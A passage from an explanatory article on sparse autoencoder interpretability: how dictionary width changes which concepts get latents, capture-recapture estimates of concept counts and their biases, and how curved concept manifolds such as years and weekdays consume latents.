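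Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found an example of the opposite, in which the narrower dictionary had the combination and the wider one had the parts. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, one latent fired on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. They could write its direction as a mixture of latents from a dictionary of 131,072, where the films and the electrical device had their own latents. Someone checking for Einstein would count him as covered in a dictionary with an Einstein latent, but not in one with only the three parts.

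For the embedding models that Peng, Kleinberg and Garg studied, larger dictionaries mostly kept the smaller ones' latents and added more. About 70% of the latents in their 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in each of five larger dictionaries. The larger dictionaries had about as many broad latents as the smaller ones, plus a long tail of narrow latents.

### Estimating how many concepts are missing

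Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching another batch. If 30% of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about 30% of all the fish. The same reasoning could in principle estimate how many concepts a model has. Suppose two dictionaries have 10,000 latents each and share 3,000. The estimated total is

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 10{,}000}{3{,}000} \approx 33{,}300$$

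and each dictionary covers about 30% of it. This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real model, because it assumes that every latent matches one concept and that every concept is equally likely to be learned.

Both assumptions are wrong, and they bias the result in opposite directions. In all three cases in the table, each dictionary has 10,000 latents and the two share 3,000, so the formula gives 33,300.

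| What the dictionaries learn | Concepts in the model |
|---|---|
| Each concept has the same 30% chance of being learned | 33,300 |
| 2,000 common concepts are always learned, and 64,000 rare ones have a 1 in 8 chance | 66,000 |
| 6,000 latents match concepts, each with a 50% chance of being learned, and 4,000 are arbitrary | 12,000 |

In the second case, each dictionary learns the 2,000 common concepts and 8,000 of the rare ones. They share all the common concepts but only 1,000 of the rare ones. Agreement on the common concepts makes the dictionaries look more complete than they are, so the estimate is half the true number.

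In the third case, the arbitrary latents match nothing in the other dictionary. Without them, the estimate would be 6,000 × 6,000 / 3,000, or 12,000, so they almost triple it. Feature splitting has a similar effect. If one dictionary divides San Francisco into restaurants and landmarks, and another by neighbourhood, the four or more resulting latents may have no matches even though both dictionaries cover the city.

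The assumption that every latent has an equal chance of a match is clearly false for real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia-160M. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each other run, 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, would have no match in any of the other eight. The actual share was about 35%. It fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it significantly better than one that does not.

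This pattern could arise if there are very many rare concepts and each run learns a different small part of them, in which case the formula's estimate is too low. It could also arise if many latents are arbitrary, which would make the estimate too high. We cannot distinguish these explanations from the number of matches alone. Training more SAEs also cannot reveal a concept that every SAE of the same design fails to learn.

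### Concepts that use up many latents

A wider dictionary could use most of its extra latents on concepts that a narrower one already covers, especially when a concept is not a single direction. For example, language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a loop and years along a curve. An SAE can approximate a curve with latents that each cover a short stretch of it, and more latents give a closer fit.

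Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a decision about how many latents to give each concept. If concept $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs and has a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ with $n_i$ latents, the SAE minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $N$ is the width. Suppose a curved concept is present on 10% of tokens and an extra latent would lower its loss by 0.001. The average loss would fall by 0.0001. A latent for a new concept that is present on one token in 100,000 can lower the average by at most about 0.00001, even if it reconstructs the concept perfectly. The SAE does better by adding a tenth-of-a-percent improvement to the common concept than by learning the rare one.

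To see what this does to coverage, they assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on each concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts with at least one latent grows in proportion to the width. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows as

$$N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide covers only five times as many concepts.

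In the simulation, only the most common concept was curved, and every other concept needed a single latent. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million concepts, because the other 97 million latents went to the curved concept.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. They estimate that $\alpha$ might be 0.5 to 0.7, based on how often latents fire in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, but latents may not match concepts closely enough for this to be reliable. When they trained small SAEs on points spread over the surface of a sphere in several dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05, low enough to cause the problem. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a concept could be strong or weak, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. They consider the second situation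 more realistic.

They also looked for crowded latents in Gemma Scope. If thousands of latents covered one curve, many should point in almost the same direction as a neighbour. In some of the SAEs, only 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in the SAE they examined closely, those neighbours were dead.

Anthropic's results for Claude 3 Sonnet do not settle the question either. In Michaud and colleagues' model, the frequency of the rarest concept that a dictionary learns falls as $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ if curved concepts use up latents and as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ if they do not. The frequency in Anthropic's rule falls roughly as $N^{-1}$, where $N$ counts only live latents. This is equally consistent with most latents going to curved concepts and a small $\beta$, or with new latents going to new concepts and a small $\alpha$.

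Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of the problem in a real model. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, they trained SAEs of five designs on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and studied how the SAEs represented concepts such as years, colours, temperatures and days of the week. A few directions were enough to contain each concept's curve, but the SAEs used many more latents, whose roles partly overlapped. In most SAEs, some of the latents for years fired on years with the same last digit, and others carried information about the decade.

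A check like Anthropic's could easily give the wrong answer for such a concept. A dictionary with one latent for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s has enough information to specify 1987, but neither latent's description is specific to that year. Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that curves help explain why different training runs produce different dictionaries, since the same curve can be divided into stretches in many ways.

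Bhalla and colleagues propose looking for groups of latents instead of single ones. Their method fits a statistical model of which latents fire together more or less often than their individual firing rates would predict. On one of the Llama SAEs, it found groups for temperature, colours and political bias without using labels. It also found a group that nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Counting such groups would measure coverage of curved concepts more fairly, but Bhalla and colleagues describe the method as an unreliable workaround, because many latents respond to more than one concept and blur the boundaries between groups.
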